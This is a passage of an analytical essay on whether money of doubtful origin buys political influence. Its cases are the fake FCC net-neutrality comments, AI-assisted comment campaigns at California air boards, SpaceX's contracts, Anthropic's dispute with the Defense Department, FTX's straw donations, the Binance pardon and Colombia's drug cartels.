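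Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T, Charter and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real people with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to the attorney general's report, which Common Dreams (2021) quotes. One comment was submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. A 19-year-old college student produced another 7.7 million fake comments on the other side of the debate.

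Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had known directly about the fraud, so these companies, which stood to gain, paid none of the penalty.

The fake comments probably didn't change the result. The FCC's Republican majority had wanted the repeal before the comments arrived, and the commission approved it 3–2 in December 2017. The attorney general's report says only that the comments gave the repeal "cover."

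The comments seemed to come from ordinary people, so they could work without anyone at the FCC trusting Broadband for America. Someone using stolen money could have bought the same comments at the same 50-cent price.

### AI and comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Schneier on Security (2021) noted that investigators caught the 2017 campaign because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments in bulk. Agencies can set aside thousands of identical letters much more easily than thousands that software has worded differently.

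In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

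It isn't certain that AI wrote any of these emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using it in this campaign. It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three knew nothing about the ones sent in their names. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Planning Magazine reported that by June 2026 the agency had judged the emails suspect after checking their language and metadata.

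Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, has not said who paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference."

He had an interest in saying so, and the board had many other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that the gas company and its allies had already weakened the rules by lobbying openly. Board members cited the cost to property owners and the strain on the power grid. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, so the emails could have decided it, but nobody has shown that they did.

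Similar complaints came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the emails that air regulators received in their names. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) identifies the sender as an industry association called the Common Sense Coalition. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns.

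On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1159, a law on AI in public participation that passed both chambers with no votes against. Under the bill as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* analyzed it, an AI system would not count as a "person" or "member of the public" with a right to comment. That would let an agency reject comments that an AI submits as itself, but the disputed emails came under the names of real residents.

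## Government partnership: SpaceX and the United States

A company can try to sway a rule through a charity or under someone else's name, but a government contractor has to deliver something that works. If it does so for long enough, the agency may have nobody else to buy from. SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk founded in 2002, is the clearest recent American example.

### How SpaceX became hard to replace

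NASA backed SpaceX in 2006, before the company had reached orbit. The space shuttle was due to retire, and NASA wanted private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and the fourth succeeded in September 2008, when Musk had almost run out of money. NASA placed its first large order that December.

| Year | Buyer | What SpaceX agreed to do | Approximate value |
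|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | NASA | Develop a cargo rocket and capsule | $278 million |
| 2008 | NASA | Fly 12 cargo missions | $1.6 billion |
| 2014 | NASA | Develop and fly a capsule for astronauts | $2.6 billion |
| 2021 | National Reconnaissance Office | Build spy satellites | $1.8 billion |
| 2025 | Space Force | Launch 28 military missions | $5.9 billion |
| 2026 | Space Force | Launch 18 more | $1.6 billion |

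NASA did not want to depend on one company for astronaut flights, so in 2014 it also gave Boeing a $4.2 billion contract. SpaceX's Dragon capsule first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's capsule first did so in 2024, but it had thruster trouble, and NASA brought the crew home in a Dragon.

Military launches were harder to get into. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had no competitor for the main launches from 2006. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for giving ULA a large order without competition, and settled. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2015, after a review that took about two years and cost the Air Force more than $60 million. In 2016 SpaceX won its first competed military launch, for which ULA did not bid. The price was $82.7 million, about 40 percent less than the Air Force had expected to pay. By August 2020 the military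 was relying on both companies for more than 30 heavy launches, according to Strout (2020), *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*.

SpaceX could charge less partly because it lands and reuses its boosters. Meanwhile, ULA stopped selling the Atlas V, which used Russian engines that Congress had restricted after Russia seized Crimea, and retired the last Delta in 2024. The military did not certify their replacement, Vulcan, until March 2025. For several years, a new customer with a large satellite had almost no American alternative to SpaceX's rockets.

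Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, then gave the government a second reason to need the company. Ukraine's army has relied on it since 2022, and the Pentagon has paid for some of that service since 2023. In 2022 Musk affected a military operation more directly than most lobbyists could have, when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

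Jurvetson (2026), an early investor in SpaceX, reports in *The Q1 Rocket Report is out* that the company launched 99 percent of US spacecraft and 86 percent of the world's in the first quarter of 2026, with the same shares by weight. These figures exaggerate the government's dependence on SpaceX, because most of what it launches is its own Starlink satellites. Military orders are a better guide. In April 2025 the Space Force divided $13.5 billion in launch contracts among SpaceX, ULA and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, and SpaceX got 28 of the 54 launches, according to *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms* (Albon, 2025).

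Even that may understate the problem, because some rivals are not ready to compete. In July 2026 the Space Force ordered 18 Falcon 9 launches for $1.6 billion (Aviation Week, 2026, *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats*). Federal records show only one offer for the largest part of that order, according to *Space Force launch order, July 2026 ($1.16 billion)* (2026), a page on the campaigning website Follow the Grift. The same month, the Space Force let two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, compete for future launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*).

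### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk left his post in the Trump administration at the end of May 2025 and began attacking the president's tax and spending bill. On June 5 Trump wrote that canceling Musk's government contracts would be the easiest way to save billions. Musk answered that SpaceX would decommission its Dragon spacecraft, but withdrew the threat within hours. *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions* (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025) described the threat to decommission Dragon as a danger to NASA's missions. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter that no US spacecraft other than Dragon could take astronauts to the space station, and that the country was depending on one individual for important security services.

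Four days later, an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut*, 2025). According to Firstpost, the agencies had to list each contract and state whether a competitor could do the job. Officials concluded that they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the review in July, and Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025) quotes the Journal's report.

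The official purpose of the contract review was to find waste. But Reuters had reported in June that the White House wanted the information for possible retaliation, and that the Pentagon was considering a smaller role for SpaceX in Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* repeats both points and puts the company's federal contracts at roughly $22 billion.

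The review suggests that Trump's threat was mostly empty, at least in the short run. The evidence is imperfect because it comes from unnamed officials, and the agencies that filled in the scorecards were SpaceX's customers, who had their own reasons to say they could not manage without it. The quarrel also cooled before anybody tried to cancel a major contract.

SpaceX kept its contracts, but its importance did not protect Musk from two unfavorable decisions. Congress passed the bill he had attacked, which ended a tax credit for buyers of electric cars, the product of his other large company, Tesla. Five days before the quarrel, Trump had withdrawn the nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA, though he nominated Isaacman again that November.

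Musk's threat was not very credible either. SpaceX would have been breaking a contract with one of its biggest customers, and it needs federal licenses to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. US agencies supplied 20.9 percent of its 2025 revenue, according to *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026). Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) puts total revenue at about $18.7 billion, so the government's share was about $3.9 billion. That figure for total revenue includes Musk's AI company xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026, so the rocket and satellite business alone depended on the government somewhat more. Each side could hurt the other badly and neither could leave quickly, although the government can pay for rivals to SpaceX if it has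 several years.

A contractor can also keep government work without being hard to replace. In May 2025 the White House proposed ending NASA's expensive Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule after three flights. Fortune (2026) reported that Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other contractors lobbied lawmakers whose constituents worked on the program, and that by July Senator Ted Cruz was leading a push to restore about $6.7 billion. Jobs and lobbying protected that program, whereas SpaceX's contracts survived a review that included questions about competitors.

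### Musk's rockets, donations and government post

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, the most any individual donor reported, and most of it went to helping elect Trump. As a federal contractor, SpaceX could not lawfully have given any of this money. The ban does not cover a contractor's owners, however, so it does little to limit political spending when one person controls the company. Follow the Grift reports that Musk was to keep about 82 percent of shareholder votes after SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026.

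Trump then chose Musk to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that cut federal staff and spending. Musk held the post from January to May 2025 while still running SpaceX. It gave him influence inside agencies that buy from his companies and regulate them, which is different from the influence of a supplier or donor.

The dates of SpaceX's contracts mostly rule out Musk's politics as the reason it won them. The company won its main NASA contracts under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and its spy satellite contract long before Musk became a major donor. The $5.9 billion award came while he was at DOGE, but the Space Force had opened that competition in 2023, and SpaceX was already the cheapest and busiest launch provider. Musk's politics may have affected smaller decisions that outsiders can't see.

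The June quarrel comes closest to separating the three sources of influence, because Musk had left his post and lost the president's goodwill, yet SpaceX kept its contracts. However, officials may have expected the two men to reconcile, and Musk gave $15 million to Republican Super PACs later that month. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) includes a photograph of him in China in May 2026 with a business delegation that accompanied Trump. SpaceX warned investors that Musk's actions could have "a positive or negative impact" on its relations with customers and regulators, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

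Musk's clearest return on his election spending was probably the DOGE post, and a donor whose stolen money passed as earned might have been offered something similar. Musk also put about $100 million from earlier businesses into SpaceX, and stolen money could have paid for the rockets just as well. But SpaceX took 14 years to win its first military launch contract that was open to competition. A thief would have had to hide the theft all that time while building a real company, which by then would no longer have needed stolen money.

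### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A capable supplier can still lose the government's business, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had agreed in July 2025 to pay the AI company up to $200 million over two years. Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute using emails and sworn statements from both sides.

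In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The department held that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

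Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The department then formally labeled Anthropic a risk and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the contract.

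Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the law Hegseth cited. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department was running it. But Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

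The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more willing to defer to the department, and on September 25 it rejected Anthropic's challenge 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's lack of access to a model after delivery does not fully address this fear, because the company could build restrictions into a future model before delivering it. Lin thought the government had shown no real basis for the fear. The department tests each new model, but the judges disagreed about how far it must trust Anthropic.

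The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban on dealing with military contractors and from most of the civilian agencies' bans. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

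The most obvious difference from SpaceX is that Anthropic was easier to replace. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and an office can switch AI models in months, while a rival rocket may take a decade to develop. Anthropic also refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, whereas SpaceX kept flying. If Musk had actually grounded the Dragon, the government might have treated him more harshly than it treated Anthropic.

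The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his deputies emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected users. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. By offering a better product, Anthropic seems to have regained some of the access it lost in the quarrel.

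### What a contractor has to reveal

The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. None of the other four goods involves such close vetting of the buyer of influence. Museums and campaigns mostly check whether a gift will embarrass them or break a rule. An agency looks more closely because it has to rely on its contractor for years.

A company bidding for a federal contract generally has to name its immediate owner and its highest-level owner. It must also disclose whether it or its leaders have recent convictions or pending charges for offenses such as fraud, theft, bribery and tax evasion. A known criminal enterprise must either disclose its record and probably lose the contract, or lie and commit another federal crime. The official awarding the contract must also find that the company has a satisfactory record of integrity. If an agency finds that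 it doesn't, the agency can debar the company, usually for up to three years, and other agencies must normally respect that.

For classified work, the company must also report foreign owners, lenders and income, and its senior executive and security officer must hold clearances. Investigators check these officers' criminal records and debts, and look for "unexplained affluence," meaning wealth that their known income can't account for. Somebody known to live on criminal money would fail. The government can also hold these particular humans responsible, which raises a difficulty for a company run by an AI.

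Audits are a weaker barrier. When the government agrees to repay a contractor's costs, its auditors examine the contractor's accounts, and invented customers or payments to a known criminal group would be hard to explain. But the auditors mainly check how the government's money was spent, not where the founder got the money to start the company. Fixed-price contracts for commercial products usually get much lighter scrutiny.

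These checks work best against money the authorities already know is criminal. A thief with no record and a plausible story about an earlier business might pass most of them, though the search for unexplained wealth would be a serious risk.

The government can also be lenient with a company it needs. Agencies may choose not to debar an offender, and an agency head can make exceptions for one already debarred. In March 2025 the Air Force picked Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, while the company still faced the criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

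## Stolen money that passed as earned: FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried had no criminal record and a convincing explanation for his wealth. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. His own fortune reached an estimated $26 billion, according to Cyprus Mail. Much of the money he donated to politicians had been deposited by FTX's customers for safekeeping. The politicians thought it came from his business profits, and hardly anyone outside the company knew its real source until November 2022.

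FTX comes closest of any case to testing whether influence depends on money being lawfully earned or only on it seeming to be, because the money was stolen and the recipients believed it was earned. The test is imperfect because FTX was also a working exchange with real customers and fee income, so officials may have listened to the company as much as to the donor.

### From customers' accounts to campaigns

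Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and the theft depended on customers' money ending up there. In FTX's early years, customers often deposited dollars into Alameda's bank accounts. When FTX asked a California bank for its own account, the bank refused to open one until FTX got a license, and said that any account holding customers' money would need extra checks. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried then got around the bank's requirements by having his staff create a shell company, North Dimension, which got an account by posing as a trading business. Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* describes the February 2023 indictment containing this allegation.

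Bankman-Fried also had programmers change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts from the exchange, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. Alameda passed some of the money to FTX executives and recorded the payments as loans. The executives then acted as straw donors, giving the money to campaigns and political committees in their own names.

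Bankman-Fried had two main straw donors, one for each side of politics. Prosecutors said that he "did not want to be known as a left-leaning partisan" and did not want his name publicly attached to Republicans either. Campaign records indicate that Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, was the donor to the left, and Ryan Salame, who ran its Bahamian subsidiary, was the donor to the right. *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars* (Schwartz, 2023) reports that a political consultant told Singh that "being the center-left face of our spending" would mean giving to many causes "for transactional purposes." Singh gave $1.1 million to an LGBTQ political committee in July 2022. Straw donors also let Bankman-Fried give more to a candidate after he had reached the legal limit himself.

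The straw donors mainly concealed Bankman-Fried's politics. The theft needed little extra disguise because people already thought FTX was rich. A campaign treasurer who looked up Singh or Salame would have found a senior executive at a booming company, an ordinary kind of large donor.

Several totals for the donations are in circulation, and they cover different things.

| Amount | Which donations |
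|---|---|
| $39.9 million | Reported in Bankman-Fried's own name for 2021 and 2022 |
| At least $23.7 million | Reported in Salame's name, nearly all for Republicans |
| $8.3 million | Reported in Singh's name, mostly for Democrats |
| $93 million | Political donations by FTX's group of companies, according to its bankruptcy lawyers |
| Over $100 million | Political contributions listed in an internal Alameda spreadsheet, according to prosecutors |

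The first three add up to $71.9 million. The larger totals may include dark money. Bankman-Fried later said he had given as much to Republicans as to Democrats that way, which outsiders can't easily check. In November 2022 one of the straw donors, apparently Singh, told him that about $80 million in donations had passed through the donor's own bank account. That is nearly ten times Singh's publicly recorded donations. The Federal Election Commission's records show no contributions from Alameda.

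Prosecutors also counted more than 300 unlawful contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars. They called these unlawful because a straw donor's name was on them or a company had paid for them, not because the money was stolen.

### What Bankman-Fried got

Roll Call found that FTX executives and staff had supported more than 40 percent of the members of the Congress elected in 2022, either directly or through super PACs that spent on their races. About one in three members received direct donations. Bankman-Fried also became a frequent visitor to Capitol Hill. He testified to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2021, and in 2022 to the agriculture committees of both chambers, which oversee part of the crypto market. Members of Congress were asking him how the law should protect crypto customers during the same period in which he was stealing his own customers' deposits.

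White House visitor logs show that Bankman-Fried also met Steve Ricchetti, a senior adviser to President Biden, in April and May 2022. He had been one of the largest donors to Biden's 2020 campaign (Schwartz, 2024, *Campaign finance charges against girlfriend of FTX exec show political fallout*). The logs don't show whether he got the meetings as a donor or as the head of a large exchange.

Bankman-Fried's best access was probably to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts. Its chairman, Rostin Behnam, told senators in December 2022 that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months. Behnam said the meetings were about an application from FTX, which had bought a small CFTC-licensed exchange and wanted permission to let customers trade with borrowed money without a broker. If so, FTX got the meetings the way any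 applicant would, and a thief with cash but no exchange would have had no application to discuss.

FTX also bought public standing. In 2021 it agreed to pay $135 million over 19 years to put its name on the Miami basketball arena, which Miami-Dade County owns. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, committed more than $130 million in 2022, some of it to research on AI safety. FTX also had a small partnership with Ukraine's government, which it helped to convert donated cryptocurrency into ordinary money after Russia's full-scale invasion.

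Bankman-Fried's money was less effective in elections. In 2022 Protect Our Future, a super PAC he funded, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in a Democratic House primary in Oregon. Flynn lost badly to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Later crypto and AI super PACs had similar trouble with lawful money, so his loss isn't evidence that stolen money works less well. Protect Our Future also backed several winners, mostly in safe Democratic districts, but some of them would have won anyway.

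### The bill that did not pass

FTX most wanted friendlier rules for crypto trading from Congress. In August 2022 Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have put the CFTC in charge of exchanges for bitcoin and other tokens that count as commodities. The industry expected the CFTC to be easier to deal with than the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the CFTC already supervised an FTX business.

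Bankman-Fried promoted the bill in public and in private. It is hard to say how much of the text he influenced, but other people in crypto thought he had too much influence over it. They worried that the bill would burden decentralized exchanges, which competed with FTX and used software to match traders without a company in the middle. Their complaint resembles Stigler's theory that established firms use regulation to hold back competitors.

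The bill never got a vote in either chamber. The CFTC had not approved FTX's application when the company collapsed, and FTX then withdrew it. Bankman-Fried therefore got neither the law nor the license, the two largest things he wanted from the government.

The FTX case doesn't show that stolen money can't buy legislation. The bill was only three months old when FTX failed, and few bills of that size pass so quickly. The crypto industry has since spent far more, apparently all of it lawful, and has got only one of its two big bills through Congress. FTX might have got a law too if the fraud had lasted a few more years.

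### November 2022

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the larger exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of that token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX stopped paying them on November 8, the day of the midterm elections. Binance agreed to buy FTX but backed out the next day. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

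By then the campaigns had spent most of what they had received, and as with Allen Stanford's gifts, repayment could not change the elections.

FTX's allies left within days. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10. Miami-Dade County said on the day of the bankruptcy filing that it would end the arena deal. Lawmakers began announcing that they would give their FTX donations to charity, but the company's new managers warned in December that they could still ask for the money back. Three national Democratic committees said they would set aside more than $1.1 million to return. Beto O'Rourke, who was running for governor of Texas, had returned $1 million just before the collapse because his campaign had not asked for it. In February 2023, the new managers wrote to other recipients to ask for repayment by the end of the month.

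The Sacklers kept their name on museums for more than ten years after a Purdue company first pleaded guilty, while FTX lost its allies in a week. One reason is that FTX's crime was easier to understand and its victims were easier to find. Another is that FTX was broke, so a senator who cut off Bankman-Fried gave up no future donations, whereas a museum that cut off the Sacklers did. Many of Bankman-Fried's allies left before anyone had proved a theft. He lost his money, his company and his reputation at almost the same time, so we can't tell from this case which loss mattered most.

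The case favors the appearance hypothesis, but only for access and public standing. Until the week FTX collapsed, stolen money seems to have bought both about as easily as earned money would have. Most of the midterm donations came in 2021 and 2022, so the arrangement worked for less than two years, whereas Stanford's gifts went unchallenged for eight. Two years is long enough to get many meetings, but securing a major law or making a government agency dependent usually takes longer, and each extra year gives customers another chance to ask for their money back.

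### The conviction and the pardon request

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022, the day before he was due to testify to Congress about the collapse. On November 2, 2023, a jury in New York convicted him of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion.

None of the seven counts was for campaign finance. The terms of Bankman-Fried's extradition from the Bahamas had moved that charge to a second trial, and prosecutors dropped it in December 2023. At the sentencing, a prosecutor still called the donations "the largest election crime in the United States' history," according to ArcaMax's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*. Singh admitted his part in the scheme when he testified for the government. Salame pleaded guilty to a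 campaign finance conspiracy and to running an unlicensed money business, and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison.

In the last known branch of the case, prosecutors in August 2024 charged Michelle Bond, a former crypto lobbyist and Salame's partner, who had run for Congress in 2022 and lost. They alleged that a $400,000 consulting agreement paid for with FTX's money was a sham and that she used the payment to finance her campaign. A candidate may spend any amount of her own money on the race, so disguising a contribution as a consulting fee gets around contribution limits without straw donors.

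Bankman-Fried's appeal rested partly on the claim that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. Some of the investments did turn out well. FTX's stake in Anthropic helped substantially to repay customers after the bankruptcy, as White notes, but its success did not make the stolen money lawful. In June 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction, writing that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, whatever he believed about returning it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

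Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the same week that the court ruled, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He had said he "absolutely" wanted one but would not say whether his family was lobbying the White House, according to Altus (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried says he 'absolutely' wants a presidential pardon*. His parents had reportedly approached people close to President Trump, and in March 2025 Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the Democrats' biggest donors, had given an unauthorized interview from prison to the conservative host Tucker Carlson.

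Bankman-Fried's bid for a pardon has not worked so far. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s pardon bid faces bipartisan pushback in Congress* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June the Justice Department listed the request as pending, and the White House pointed to Trump's statement in January that he had no plans to grant it. On July 15 the Senate adopted, without objection, a resolution opposing any clemency for him, *Expressing the sense of the Senate that under no circumstances should Samuel* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The resolution can't bind the president. Its sponsors, Cynthia Lummis and Ruben Gallego, are the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's digital assets subcommittee, as Bitcoin News points out, and crypto super PACs had helped to elect Gallego. Crypto's allies in Congress have good reason to distance themselves from Bankman-Fried, since he is the industry's most famous criminal.

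From prison, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court on September 10, 2026, to review his conviction and the forfeiture, which he calls a "crushing fine" in his petition (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

### The pardon of Binance's founder

Changpeng Zhao, whose announcement had helped set off the run on FTX, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program at Binance. The company also pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. US officials said it had let criminals and people in sanctioned countries such as Iran move money through the exchange. Zhao paid a $50 million fine, stepped down as chief executive and served four months in prison in 2024. Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

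Unlike Bankman-Fried, Zhao still owned most of his company, the world's largest crypto exchange, and was still one of the richest people in the world, so he and Binance could keep hiring lobbyists and doing business with people in power. Binance hired a Washington firm that registered to lobby for it and disclosed receiving $450,000 for about a month's work in the autumn of 2025. The firm listed "executive relief" among its issues.

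Critics of the pardon care more about Binance's links to World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that Trump's family partly owns. In 2025 MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, used World Liberty's stablecoin to pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin keeps the interest on the money behind it. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion earns $80 million a year until the holder cashes in the tokens. Bloomberg also reported that Binance had written the token's basic code. Zhao said the article was full of errors and threatened to sue. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Zhao of helping one of Trump's crypto ventures and then lobbying for a pardon.

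The White House replied that Trump had used his constitutional power to correct an injustice. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency," without alleging fraud or identifying any victims. Trump told CBS that he did not know who Zhao was.

The point about victims is partly fair, since prosecutors never accused Zhao of stealing customers' deposits, and most people would think Bankman-Fried's crime was worse. But weak controls on money laundering can seriously harm people whom a prosecutor can't name, because they are the victims of whoever moved the money. No public evidence shows that Trump granted the pardon in return for the stablecoin deal. He also pardoned Ross Ulbricht, who created the online drug market Silk Road and had no exchange, so a business link can't be the only way to get a pardon.

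Even so, a conviction doesn't always end influence. After admitting it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing kept its contracts and the authority the agency had given it, and Zhao kept a company that investors and politicians' relatives wanted to deal with. Zhao's case is weaker evidence about money that everyone knows to be criminal, because the courts never treated most of his fortune as the proceeds of crime, and he lawfully kept what remained after paying his fine.

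## Money known to be criminal: the Colombian drug cartels

The people who received FTX's money believed it was honestly earned. In Colombia, from the late 1970s on, cocaine traffickers paid politicians who usually knew or suspected where the money came from. If either of the two hypotheses about lawful money is right, those payments should have bought less influence. This is hard to test because the traffickers also had gunmen, so it is often unclear whether an official gave in to money or to fear.

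The traffickers most wanted to avoid extradition to the United States, which had signed a treaty with Colombia in 1979. They could bribe or frighten judges in Colombia, but not in the United States.

### Escobar's seat in Congress

Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel, began his public career with charity. He paid for nearly a hundred neighborhood committees and set out to build 5,000 homes for slum families. According to Rubio's *Colombia* (2016), he then tried to run for Congress with New Liberalism, an anti-corruption party led by Luis Carlos Galán. Galán and a close colleague, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, rejected him at a rally in Medellín. A faction of the much larger Liberal Party took him instead, and in March 1982 he won election to the House of Representatives as an alternate, sharing the seat of the lawyer Jairo Ortega.

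Suspicion did him little harm at first. A leading magazine called him a Robin Hood, and Spain's Socialist Party invited him to Madrid for the inauguration of its new prime minister.

Lara became justice minister and pursued the traffickers. Ortega and Escobar responded by producing a check that a trafficker had written to New Liberalism, which Escobar had arranged as a trap. But in August 1983 the newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted its report of Escobar's 1976 arrest for cocaine smuggling. Lara got Escobar's parliamentary immunity lifted so that a murder case could reopen, and Escobar announced in January 1984 that he was leaving politics. Gunmen killed Lara that April. Two more gunmen murdered the newspaper's editor in December 1986, and the Inter American Press Association's *Guillermo Cano Isaza* gives the newspaper's campaign against the drug trade as a possible motive.

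### The extradition ban of 1991

Traffickers had allegedly helped finance President Belisario Betancur, who promised during the 1982 campaign not to extradite Colombians. After Lara's murder, Betancur extradited them anyway. Escobar felt cheated, and one of his political allies advised him that threats would work better than bribes. Hundreds of police officers, judges and journalists were murdered in the 1980s and early 1990s, along with four presidential candidates, including Galán. Serafino (1998) notes in *Colombia* that many people held the Medellín cartel responsible for much of this violence.

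In 1991 an elected assembly wrote a new constitution for Colombia. The Medellín cartel and its rival in Cali were at war, but they agreed to divide the work of influencing the assembly: Cali would bribe delegates and Medellín would kidnap people. The assembly banned the extradition of Colombians. Pablo Escobar, the leader of the Medellín cartel, surrendered the same day and moved into a prison built to his specifications. He escaped in 1992, and security forces killed him in December 1993.

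Polls that year found that 86 percent of Colombians opposed extradition, so many delegates could have voted for the ban without a bribe, even though it looks like the biggest thing drug money ever bought in Colombia. Some of that public opposition may have come from fear of more bombs, in which case Escobar's violence, not his money, would have produced it.

### The Cali cartel and Ernesto Samper

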